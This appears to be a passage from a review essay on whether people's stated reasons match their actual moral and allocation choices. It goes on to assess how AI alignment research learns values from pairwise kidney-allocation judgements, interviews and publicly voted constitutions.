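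McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded only people who had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it when they first explained their judgement. This left 52 people, of whom 8 were dumbfounded. In a second study, they also checked whether people applied the harm reason consistently in other situations. Few people did all three.

These stricter criteria could lead to the opposite mistake. Someone with two reasons might write down only one, and the researchers would then count the other as a rationalisation. Still, dumbfounding probably does happen, though much less often than Haidt's 68% suggests, at least when no interviewer is pressing people. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, quotes a report by Haidt and Björklund that giving people a second mental task made them more dumbfounded without changing their judgements. We would expect this if people had to think hard to find reasons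 but not to reach a judgement.

Cushman and colleagues point out that dumbfounded people may still have an explicit rule. Someone who cannot explain why incest is wrong can still state the rule "incest is wrong", and that rule is enough to account for the judgement. Likewise, someone who writes "it was closest to equal" could still have used that rule even if she cannot say why equality matters.

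### Defending an answer they never gave

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people how much they agreed with statements about moral principles or current issues, then secretly reversed some of their answers. When participants turned the survey's pages, a slip of paper with some of the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reworded ones underneath. The ratings stayed the same, but two of the statements now meant the opposite. For example, someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should.

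The researchers then asked participants to explain their ratings. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Psychologists call this "choice blindness". About half of the participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

These people seem to have been sincere, but their arguments cannot have been the reasons for their original answers. So a sensible justification is not enough to show how someone reached an answer. If a researcher falsely told our participant that she had given Dana 4 and Eli 12, the participant might write that she chose this allocation because it had the larger total.

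However, the experiment does not show that people's explanations are usually false. People may remember their real reasons when nobody has changed their answers, and invent reasons only when something has gone wrong. Some participants may have assumed they had misread the statement the first time. Others may have had weak opinions, or seen good arguments on both sides.

### Finding the rule that pays

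These studies are all about moral judgement in general, and none of them involved dividing anything. Experiments on allocation have looked instead at how people are influenced by their own gain and by what they think others would choose, which they may leave out when they give their reasons.

In *Fair Shares*, Konow (2000) had pairs of students prepare letters for mailing. In one version, everyone prepared ten letters, but one student in each pair earned more per letter, such as 75 cents instead of 25. Konow explained in the instructions that this difference was arbitrary. Each pair earned $10 in total. When uninvolved students who received a fixed fee divided the money, 21 of 24 split it equally.

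Another 36 students, each with a higher rate than their partner, divided the money between themselves and that partner. They kept 59% on average. Immediately afterwards, Konow unexpectedly asked them to divide the earnings of two strangers, one of whom had the same high rate as they did. They now had nothing to gain, but they gave that stranger 56% on average, significantly more than the uninvolved students had given. About half of those who had taken extra for themselves used the same division for the strangers.

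Konow concludes that many of them had persuaded themselves that a higher rate deserved a larger share. One wrote, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason." They may instead have wanted to look consistent, because the experimenter knew who had made each decision.

If Konow is right, a reason can start as an excuse and later guide people's decisions. The reason "my rate was higher" seems to have influenced how these students treated strangers a few minutes later, even though it probably did not make them want more than half.

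In *The Consistency of Fairness Rules*, Ubeda (2010) studied whether people stick to one rule as their circumstances change. The experiment, run in Oxford, had 60 students play 20 rounds, each with a new randomly chosen partner. In each round, students earned 4 tokens for every word they unscrambled, up to ten words. Each student's earnings then had a 50% chance of being halved, after which students decided how to divide the pair's remaining tokens.

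Three fairness rules could apply. One splits the tokens equally, another divides them in proportion to the words solved, and the third lets each person keep whatever they have left. Here is what a student would get under each rule in three possible rounds:

| Round | Equal split | In proportion to words solved | Keep what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| You solve 8 words and your partner 6; your earnings are halved | 20 | 22.9 | 16 |
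| You solve 8 words and your partner 6; your partner's earnings are halved | 22 | 25.1 | 32 |
| You solve 6 words and your partner 8; nothing is halved | 28 | 24 | 24 |

A different rule pays best each time, and students tended to choose whichever one did. When a student's division exactly matched one of the three rules, that rule was the most profitable of the three 77% of the time. Nobody consistently used the second or third rule, but 21 students kept everything in at least 17 of the 20 rounds, and seven split the tokens equally that often.

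Some students may only have seemed to switch rules. The choices of a student who always wanted a little more than half would match a fairness rule mainly in rounds where that rule gave them a little more than half. But at least one student reported switching, writing that they "did all three depending on the situation".

Ubeda suggests that people apply the equal split more consistently because it is less ambiguous than proportionality, which could refer to either effort or results. The equal split was less ambiguous here because there was only one pot of tokens to divide, but it was less clear for the business partners, who could equalise either profits or expenses.

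The best evidence so far that equality can be a reason people act on comes from only seven students, who kept splitting equally even when another respectable rule would have paid them more. If a student splits equally only when it pays, the explanation "it was the equal thing to do" is true but omits that the choice depended on the payoff.

### What most people would choose

People with no stake may also choose whatever they think others regard as right. Hargreaves Heap, Matakos and Weber (2022), in *Non-selfish behavior*, tried to separate this influence from people's own views about justice. They told 2,408 people in Britain, the United States and western Europe about a group who earned money by taking a quiz. The worst-performing fifth earned £20 on average, and the best-performing fifth earned £110. Participants endorsed one of four principles, then chose one of four ways to divide the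 income. After each decision, they could earn 50 pence by guessing which answer most participants had given, and the researchers used these guesses to measure the perceived norm.

| Principle | Incomes, from worst to best performers | Chose these incomes, among those who endorsed the principle | Chose them, among those who thought most people would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise inequality | £30, £60, £60, £60, £60 | 19% | 47% |
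| Maximin | £40, £40, £50, £60, £80 | 69% | 77% |
| Reward ability and talent | £20, £30, £40, £70, £110 | 17% | 35% |
| Highest average | £20, £30, £50, £70, £110 | 16% | 53% |

Only about 14% of people endorsed maximin, but half chose the division of incomes it implies, and about half expected most others to choose it. For every division, what people expected most others to choose predicted their own choice better than the principle they endorsed did. For example, people who endorsed rewarding ability had 2.6 times the odds of choosing the matching division, while those who expected most people to choose that division had 7.3 times the odds. The pattern was similar for outsiders, group members who did not know their own position, and group members who had some idea of it.

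Hargreaves Heap and colleagues conclude that norms explain these choices better than people's own preferences. But the comparison favours norms, because people guessed the norm by picking from the same lists of incomes they had chosen from, while they stated their principles in words. When another 200 people tried to pick the incomes that matched their own principle, only 45% succeeded.

Some of the apparent mismatches may also be reasonable. The highest-average division differs from the division based on ability only in giving the middle group £10 more, so the 42% of people who endorsed reward for ability but chose the highest average still picked a division close to the one their principle favours. Of those who wanted to minimise inequality, 63% chose the maximin incomes. In both the first and second rows, the richest earn twice as much as the poorest, so someone who compares them by ratio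 could think the two divisions equally unequal and prefer the one that gives the poorest more. The researchers partly address this by leaving out everyone who endorsed minimising inequality, and norms still predicted the other participants' choices better.

The guesses may also reflect people's own preferences, since someone who likes the maximin incomes may expect others to like them too. The results were similar when people guessed before choosing, so they weren't just repeating their own answer, but they could still have assumed that others would think as they did. When 302 people guessed without choosing, the highest average was the most common guess and maximin came second. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues attribute this to people guessing about a group they did not belong to, but we would also expect it if people in the main experiment had been projecting their own preferences.

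According to the paper's abstract, people who lack confidence in their preference are more likely to follow norms, but the detailed results are less clear. In a further experiment with 1,003 people, those who were more confident in their principle were slightly more likely to follow it, but less confident people were no more likely to follow the perceived norm. Instead, people who disliked ambiguity, meaning risks with unknown odds, followed the norm more often.

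Hargreaves Heap and colleagues note that participants explained their choices in the language of principles that had mostly not guided them. For example, among people who chose the maximin incomes, the most common phrase was "hard work", which sounds more like an argument for rewarding ability than for maximin. This evidence is weak, because even the most common phrases appeared in only about 1% or 2% of comments.

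People who help those who are worse off may be following a norm rather than acting out of concern. *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences* (2022), an economics discussion paper, concludes that models that ignore norms overstate how much people care about helping those who are worse off. Similarly, someone who explains her choice by saying "It was closest to equal" may have chosen the allocation she expected others to approve of, then named the feature she thought they would approve of.

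### Testing "closest to equal"

If someone chose an allocation because it was the most equal, their choice should change when a different option becomes the most equal. Researchers could test this with payoffs for three people, first offering (4, 7, 7) or (4, 5, 9), and later offering (4, 4, 10) or (4, 5, 9). Someone who wants the most equal option should reject (4, 5, 9) the first time and choose it the second time. Every option has a total of 18 and a lowest payoff of 4, so neither maximin nor a preference for the largest total favours one option over another.

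The product rule would lead to the same two choices, so the researchers would also need a question that separates it from equality, such as a choice between 5, 5 and 5 and 5, 6 and 9, where equality selects the first option and the product rule selects the second. Someone who picks the second may still care about equality but not have mentioned a condition about waste. The researchers could let her add that condition and then test the amended reason on new questions.

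When people give their reasons also matters. Once someone has written "closest to equal", she may start to follow it as a rule, just as some people changed their lottery choices to fit an axiom they had endorsed. But if she explains her choices only at the end, she may have forgotten why she made the first one. The researchers could ask half the participants for a reason after the first question and the other half after the last. If the first group chose equality more often on the later questions, writing down a reason probably changed their choices.

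The researchers could test for self-interest by making equality profitable for some participants and costly for others. They could test for norms by telling participants what an earlier group had chosen, using real groups whose choices differed. If people's choices vary with their own gain or with the group they heard about, but they all still write "closest to equal", then equality was at most part of the reason.

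Finally, the researchers could compare people's own accounts with those of observers, as Morris and colleagues did, but show the observers only the first choice. If a person's reason predicts her other choices no better than the observers' guesses do, she may have come up with it as they did, by looking at the numbers and finding something good about the option she chose.

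## Learning values from pairwise choices: the kidney allocation studies

The reasons people write down may not be the ones that led to their choices, so researchers who want software to reflect human values often collect only the choices. They usually use pairwise comparisons, in which people see two options and pick the better one. Much of this research is about which of two patients should get a single available kidney.

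### From choices to weights

Participants read about two patients, described by features such as how long each has waited and how many years of life each would gain from the transplant, and choose which one should get the kidney. Once a participant has judged many pairs, a computer finds the feature weights that make those choices most probable. Researchers can then use the weights to score patients nobody has compared.

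In the standard model, a patient's score, s, is the sum of the patient's features, each multiplied by its weight. The probability that a person chooses patient A over patient B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.2 for each year waited and 0.5 for each dependent. Patient A would gain 10 years, has waited 5 and has two dependents, so A scores 3. Patient B would gain 15 years, has waited 3 and has no dependents, so B scores 2.1. The gap is 0.9, so the person chooses A 71% of the time.

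This is the logistic model, also called the Bradley-Terry model. It resembles the formula from the hotel drinks experiment, except that the weights don't have to sum to one. Doubling all three weights raises the probability of choosing A to 86%, so larger weights can describe someone who applies the same priorities more consistently.

The model assumes that a person's weights stay the same from one question to the next. It also assumes that each patient has a single score, whoever the other patient is, and that the choice depends only on the difference between the two scores plus random noise. Under these assumptions, someone who chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time will choose A over C 84% of the time. The standard version also assumes that every extra unit of a feature counts the same and that no feature changes how much another matters.

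Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) made an early proposal to use such weights in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. Freedman and colleagues suggested using the public's judgements to break these ties.

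The researchers first asked 100 people which features of a patient a policy should and should not consider. They kept the three most popular categories, which were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients, who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or frequent) and whether they had skin cancer in remission. Even this method relied partly on what people said, because the first group's answers determined which features could have a weight.

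The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank ranked highest. The model predicts that, 81% of the time, people would choose this patient over an otherwise identical one with skin cancer in remission. But the model's weights were estimated from everyone's answers combined, so they can't show whether any individual has a rule.

In simulations, breaking ties this way meant that patients with the top profile received kidneys nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. The exact scores hardly mattered as long as their order stayed the same. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, but later work has developed the approach. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies preference elicitation (finding out what people value) to heart transplants.

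### A simple rule that no weights can represent

Suppose someone has this rule: "Favour the patient who has waited longer, unless the other would gain at least five more years of life." If both have waited equally long, this person chooses whoever would gain more. Let *a* be the weight on a year waited and *b* the weight on a year gained. Here is what three of the person's choices require:

| First patient | Second patient | The rule selects | The weights must satisfy |
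|---|---|---|---|
| Waited 3 years, gains 10 | Waited 2 years, gains 14 | First | *a* > 4*b* |
| Waited 8 years, gains 10 | Waited 2 years, gains 15 | Second | 5*b* > 6*a* |
| Waited 2 years, gains 10 | Waited 2 years, gains 15 | Second | *b* > 0 |

According to the first row, a year of waiting counts for more than four years of life, but according to the second, it counts for less than one. Both could be true only if *b* were negative, which the third row rules out.

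The computer will still produce weights. If the person answers these three questions equally often and always follows the rule, the best-fitting weights are about −0.29 for a year waited and 0.07 for a year gained. In the model, a long wait therefore counts against a patient, although the person's rule favours long waits. More varied questions would normally correct this mistake, but the model would still treat some of the person's choices as noise, even though every choice followed the rule.

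Letting each year count for a different amount would not solve the problem. Suppose Xavier has waited 3 years and would gain 10, Yasmin has waited 2 and would gain 14, and Zoe has waited 1 and would gain 18. The rule selects Xavier over Yasmin and Yasmin over Zoe, because in each pair the difference in years gained is only four. But it selects Zoe over Xavier, because she would gain eight more years. If each patient has a single score, no set of scores can match all three choices.

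People might not want to keep such a rule once they saw that it made their choices circular. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's lottery experiment, participants who had endorsed transitivity usually corrected their choices when they learned that they had violated it. But a model that can't represent circular preferences can't be used to show people that they have them.

### Rules that people describe

People do describe rules of this kind. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public. The participants imagined helping a hospital committee design its rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features should matter, then chose between the two patients in each of three pairs and explained their reasoning.

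| What participants described | Example | Assumption it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | Having dependents matters, but two count no more than one | Every extra unit counts the same |
| Ignoring small differences | A two-year difference in waiting time is too small to matter | Each patient has a single score |
| An order of priority | Compare years of life first, and look at dependents only if those are close | Each patient has a single score |
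| Features that affect each other | Dependents matter only if they are young | No feature changes how much another matters |
| A change of mind | Work hours should not matter, but they may indicate quality of life | The weights stay the same |

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise did not count every unit of a feature equally. One of them explained that losing a parent would cause enormous suffering whether the patient had one child or two. The order of priority in the third row has the same structure as the rule about waiting times, so it can lead to the same kind of circle.

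Other participants reasoned more as the model assumes. One gave a patient three points for having more dependents, more years to gain and a normal weight, and gave the other patient two points for working more hours and having waited longer. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said weighting features was closest to what they did. But they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much.

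Such people seem to have a rule that is partly explicit and partly tacit. They know which features they consider and roughly how they rank them, but their choices may be the only way to find out how many years of waiting they would trade for a year of life. They might have done better with a rating scale. People choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' study used one, and their ratings matched their choices fairly well.

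Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. One chose the patient with a dependent but said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Some wanted more information and said it might change their answer. If they guess the missing details differently on different days, their choices will look inconsistent even if their principles stay the same.

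Participants in the interviews may have made up some of their rules on the spot when asked to explain themselves. Some participants also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Keswani and colleagues had only three choices from each person, so they could not check whether the rules people described would predict their other choices.

### Good predictions from the wrong rule

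In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) developed a more flexible model that researchers can use to look for thresholds in people's choices. It first converts each feature of a patient into points, which don't have to rise evenly. For example, one dependent might be worth a point, while a second might add nothing. It then combines the points to compare the patients. The model can also let one feature affect how many points another is worth.

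To test it, they simulated people who follow rules like those in the interviews. One simulated person gives a point to the patient who would gain more years, one to each patient with dependents and one to each who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise. Across five such simulated people, the new model predicted 89% of choices and the logistic model 85%.

The two models did almost equally well at predicting the choices of 55 real people, who had each judged several hundred pairs. The new model predicted 90% of choices in both groups of participants, and the logistic model predicted 90% in one and 89% in the other. So either most of these people weighed features roughly as the logistic model assumes, or they used other rules that seldom led to different choices.

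According to the logistic model, one participant cared mainly about dependents and drinking. According to the new model, a first dependent mattered far more to this person than a second, and years of life mattered only for patients with no dependents. These accounts are very different, but the new model predicted 78% of the person's choices and the logistic model 76%, too small a difference to show which is right. Cousins and colleagues had only the choices, so they could not check either account against what the person would have said.

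A model's high accuracy is weak evidence about the rule a person follows, because many randomly generated pairs are easy. If one patient has waited longer, would gain more years and has more dependents, almost any sensible rule would favor that patient. Researchers would learn more from pairs for which the two models predict different choices. In those pairs, a system that used the wrong model would give the kidney to the wrong patient by the person's own standards.

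The new model still gives each patient a single score, so it can't represent the rule that ranks Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe in a circle. To fix this, researchers have to include the right kind of rule among the possibilities, rather than collect more data. The interviews are one way to find out which rules to include.

### Asking the same question again

Someone who holds a clear rule should give the same answer when asked the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people do this by asking them to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order to make them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

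Stability was the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a pair. In the second experiment, it averaged at least 99% for the three pairs with an obvious answer and between 86% and 88% for the three contested ones. People saw each of these pairs up to 20 times, and someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 59% on average. People were much more consistent than chance, but only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

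In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years, had waited 5 and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had waited 3 and had no dependents. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work. The first patient was chosen in 53% of answers. Stability averaged 86%, so most of the split came from disagreement between people rather than from people changing their minds.

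Haste does not seem to explain the changes. In the contested pairs, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for example an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in the pair just described. The number of differing features does not explain the changes well either, because one of the obvious pairs differed in as many features as the contested ones. People also rarely clicked on the wrong patient. They had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

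The best predictor of whether someone switched answers when a question was repeated was how close the two patients' scores were by that person's own weights. The logistic model predicts this, since noise is more likely to change the choice when the scores are close. But the researchers seem to have included the repeated answers when they estimated the weights. If so, part of the relationship is automatic, because someone who keeps switching between two patients will have estimated weights that score them about equally.

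Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger follow-up with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They estimated each person's weights only from pairs that did not repeat, and people were still more likely to change their answer when the two patients' scores were close. People went against their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Those who considered more features were less consistent.

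Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models selected the same patient across all possible pairs. They did the same for simulated people who always followed one strict rule, such as choosing the patient with more dependents and breaking ties by drinking, crimes and years gained, in that order.

| Models compared | Agreement, first experiment | Agreement, second experiment |
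|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 85% | 83% |
| Different people | 80% | 78% |
| Simulated person with one strict rule, different sessions | 90% | 89% |

People agreed with themselves only about 5 percentage points more than they agreed with others. This surprisingly small gap understates their consistency. The models used to compare a person with themselves drew on only one session each, so they were less precise than the models used to compare different people, which drew on all of each person's sessions. Even a perfect rule-follower reached only about 90% self-agreement by this measure.

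Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between the real and simulated people as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. That may be true, but someone with fixed weights and some noise would also score lower than a simulated person without noise. The follow-up has better evidence of change, because the models of a person's sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, and noise alone should not depend on how much time has passed.

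Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others changed in no clear direction. We can't tell from the choices alone whether those who simplified were settling on a rule or getting tired of the task. Their later answers would be a better guide to what they value if they were settling on a rule, but their earlier answers would be better if they were tired.

Instability also makes people harder to predict. For participants whose answers and fitted models both varied a lot, the error rate was 5% to 16% higher than for stable participants, and it grew over time. Asking only easy questions would avoid most of the wavering but would not show how a person trades one feature against another.

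### When people would rather not choose

A standard pairwise comparison requires people to pick one of the patients. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give two reasons someone might not want to choose. One is indifference, where nothing important favours either option, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. The other is conflict, where strong considerations favour each side, as when someone must save either their mother or a thousand strangers. In the logistic model, both cases have a small gap between scores, although a person may find the first trivial and the second agonising.

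People who feel such a conflict may answer at random or fall back on a single feature. One interview participant was "in a spot of indecisiveness" and went with the number of years the patient would live. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, forcing undecided people to choose made the learned preferences much less accurate on some measures and slightly less accurate on others. When the simulated people could say they were undecided, the researchers needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences.

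Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared people's answers from earlier experiments with those of language models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When given a third option, flipping a coin between the patients, people chose it across most of the pairs, while the models almost never did. Rewording that option, for example as "I need more information", made some of the models more likely to choose it, but it remained rare.

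Without the coin, 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models hide reasonable disagreement by nearly always recommending the same patient. This matters if many people consult the same system. But the 17% combines many people's answers, so it does not show that the models were more decisive than an individual person.

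The models mostly agreed with people on easy pairs but often diverged on contested ones. Using the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey, Dickerson and colleagues found that people generally put age ahead of drinking, but still chose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who rarely drank. The models' choices fitted a simple rule better than people's did, and Han and colleagues found something similar with the pirates' treasure.

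Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more decisions from each person. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58% to 77%, about the same as that of a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When a coin flip was also an option, the model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The models learned to choose the coin flip, but mostly at the wrong times, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases in which people had chosen it.

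Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, because the prompts described the task and the two patients but apparently not the person who was deciding. If one person finds a pair easy and another is torn, a model given the same prompt both times can't be right about both. But even when the models were given examples of a person's earlier choices, they did not reproduce that person's preferences.

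### Rules about the whole policy

A choice between two patients can't reveal some of the things people want, even when they answer firmly. Suppose someone thinks that patients with a criminal record should get kidneys in proportion to their numbers on the waiting list. That principle doesn't favour either of the two patients, because it depends on who gets the other kidneys.

Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable. They prove that the most extreme ones do not affect pairwise choices, so no number of comparisons could reveal them. Even if the fitted model gives a criminal record a weight of zero, a system that uses its weights could give people with a record far fewer kidneys than their share, if they also tend to have fewer years to gain. Other inseparable priorities do affect people's choices, but a researcher who assumes that each case is independent of the others will misinterpret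 them.

Many rules about equality are of this kind, including the healthcare workers' wish for equal schedules. A researcher who asked them only about single days off would learn about their concern for need but not about their concern for equality. People may also seem inconsistent because they are guessing what happened in the other cases.

### What to learn from, and when

If people have explicit rules, a researcher could learn them faster by asking than by inferring them from choices. Someone can state the rule about waiting and years gained in one sentence. To discover it from choices, the researcher would have to think of a model that includes such rules, then ask about pairs that differ by four years of life and pairs that differ by five. Hundreds of random pairs might contain few of these. Choices would still be useful for checking that people follow the rule they state and for finding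 exceptions they forgot to mention.

If people follow tacit rules, their choices are better evidence of those rules than their explanations, because they can state only part of the rule or none of it. For example, some interview participants knew which features mattered most but could not give exact weights. Researchers must still include the right kind of rule among those they consider, and test it on patients who differ from those in the original pairs.

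The logistic model produces a weight for waiting time whether or not a person has any general view about waiting, so if people judge case by case, the fitted weights don't describe any view they hold. The weights may still summarise past choices well, and even predict new ones if the patients are similar. But nobody has endorsed the trade-offs the weights imply, so there is no reason to use them to decide about a very different patient.

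The three possibilities also call for different responses when a system recommends one patient and the person it learned from prefers the other. If the person has an explicit rule, they can check whether the system applied it correctly. If their rule is tacit, it would make sense to ask them again on another day, since their choice may be noise. If they judge case by case, no rule can show that their choice is a mistake, and the only evidence against it is their earlier judgements about other patients.

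## Asking for reasons and principles as well as choices

A model fitted to someone's kidney choices can predict which patient the person would pick, but it can't show why. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes choices a poor measure of what people value. They criticise a common practice in AI of using people's choices to infer a score for every outcome, then building systems that pursue the highest score.

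They first argue that a preference only ranks options. Suppose someone prefers giving Dana 6 and Eli 9 to giving Dana 4 and Eli 12. The reason may be that Dana has less, that the gap is smaller, or that Dana did more of the work. These reasons lead to different choices once the facts change, so a system given only the ranking may extend it to new cases in ways the person would reject.

They also argue that people construct preferences from their values. In their model, a person judges the options by several criteria, weighs the criteria against each other if possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails, as in their example of a choice between staying in a democracy with a severe risk of falling into poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may think that neither option is better but that they aren't equally good either, because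 a slightly higher income in the second country wouldn't make it the better choice. A single score can't represent this, because it must either rank the two options or make them equal.

Even a perfect record of people's preferences would not show which ones a system ought to satisfy. For example, it would not show when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected could agree on. To find such standards, researchers have to ask people for their reasons and principles as well as their choices.

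### An interview about what matters

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) surveyed 500 Americans, who were representative by age, sex and politics. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them beyond the practical needs of the choice. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion is a value.

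Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one from someone who wants to know what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The participant wrote what the chatbot should consider in its answer, and the language model GPT-4 then interviewed them about it. If they had written a slogan, GPT-4 might ask what good it protects, when they had acted on it, or whom they admired for living by it. It kept returning to what they would pay attention to in such a choice. It then wrote a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to, and the participant could ask for changes.

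This format separates values that share a name. "Honesty" can be split into one card about admitting the limits of the evidence and another about noticing how one's words could mislead. If the question were about Dana and Eli, "fairness" might be split into one card about whether anyone gets too little and another about whether the shares match the work.

The researchers then merged cards that meant the same thing and had GPT-4 write stories about people who move from one value to another. In one, someone who wanted to instil discipline comes to think that curiosity does more for a sense of achievement. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most people said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the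 wisest values, they used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. Applied to the graph, it gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a high-ranking value.

Nearly everyone (97%) got a card, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. The whole process usually took about 15 minutes. The researchers also checked whether people would apply cards to questions other than the one that produced them. Participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own question and 38.3% of those from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise, but people may just approve of well-worded cards, whichever question they come from.

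The method assumes that people can't readily state their values but can say what they attend to in a concrete choice and recognise a good description of it. The method would suit people who can put only part of their rule into words. The assumption has some support from Morris and colleagues, whose participants could often report what had mattered to them in choosing a home. But participants in the moral graph study didn't go on to choose between chatbot answers, so it is unclear whether the cards would have predicted their choices.

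In one interview, the card failed to capture the participant's rule. She began by writing that abortion is murder, and GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which the chatbot should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this would encourage Muslims and Buddhists to follow a false religion. GPT-4 replied that the card was only about her own conversations, and she eventually accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". The final card did not include her condition. She had found a case where the written rule was wrong by her own standards, much as some of Jancewicz's students did when they saw what the transfer principle implied.

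The votes are also hard to interpret because GPT-4 wrote every story to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have voted yes only because the story was persuasive, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could measure this effect by showing half the participants a story in which someone moves the other way, from curiosity to discipline.

### Voting on written principles

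*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public directly for principles. Their process builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges which of two answers better fits a written list of principles, called a constitution. Those judgements replace many human choices in training.

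The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI and showed them statements about how a chatbot should behave. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. After they removed duplicates, nonsense and anything off topic, 275 remained.

To choose among these statements, the researchers used an algorithm to sort participants into two groups of people who voted similarly. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed with it in one group by the share who agreed in the other. If 86% of each group agrees, the statement scores 0.74. If everyone in one group agrees but only 72% of the other does, it scores 0.72, although the average is still 86%. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would be included.

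This is the product rule applied to agreement instead of dollars. So the researchers had to pick a rule for treating the two groups fairly before they could learn what the public thought, and the participants did not vote on that rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' levels of agreement protects a minority only if the algorithm identifies it as a separate group.

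The researchers merged and reworded the winning statements into a constitution of 75 principles. They trained one model on it and another, in the same way, on Anthropic's own constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including disability.

These results show that the constitution changed the model, but Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the model follows each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) lists this as an open question. In one test, the researchers asked the public's model about a principle in its constitution against giving information without high confidence. Its answer endorsed the principle, then added that withholding information because of low confidence could limit transparency.

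The public's principles also give little guidance on how to divide anything. One is to prefer the answer that is "most fair and impartial", and another is to treat everyone equally well. A supporter of any of the first three allocations for Dana and Eli could accept both. Two of the researchers' own statements were more specific. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups. Huang and colleagues left trade-offs between the remaining principles to the model, and they think these need much more human input.

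Participants agreed on most statements, with votes on a typical one about as lopsided as 88% to 12%. Some of this agreement may exist only because the statements leave out the difficult questions. Researchers who use votes on principles assume that people can recognise their own rule in somebody else's words, and that everyone who agrees with the words means the same thing by them. The answers Jancewicz's students gave about the transfer principle show how risky it is to assume this. Huang and colleagues suggest also showing participants examples of a model's behaviour and asking them to judge particular cases.

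An advantage of written principles is that the public can read and debate them, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues, which is much harder to do with thousands of choices by paid workers. Klingefjord and colleagues had other samples of 300 people vote on statements in a similar way, and found that people rated the interviews higher on questions such as whether they trusted the process.

### Writing the principles afterwards

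Researchers can also get principles without asking anyone to state them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers and work backwards to a constitution:

1. A language model sees one pair and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar wording or meaning.
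3. It keeps one principle from each group, at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often the principle selects the answer the person chose.
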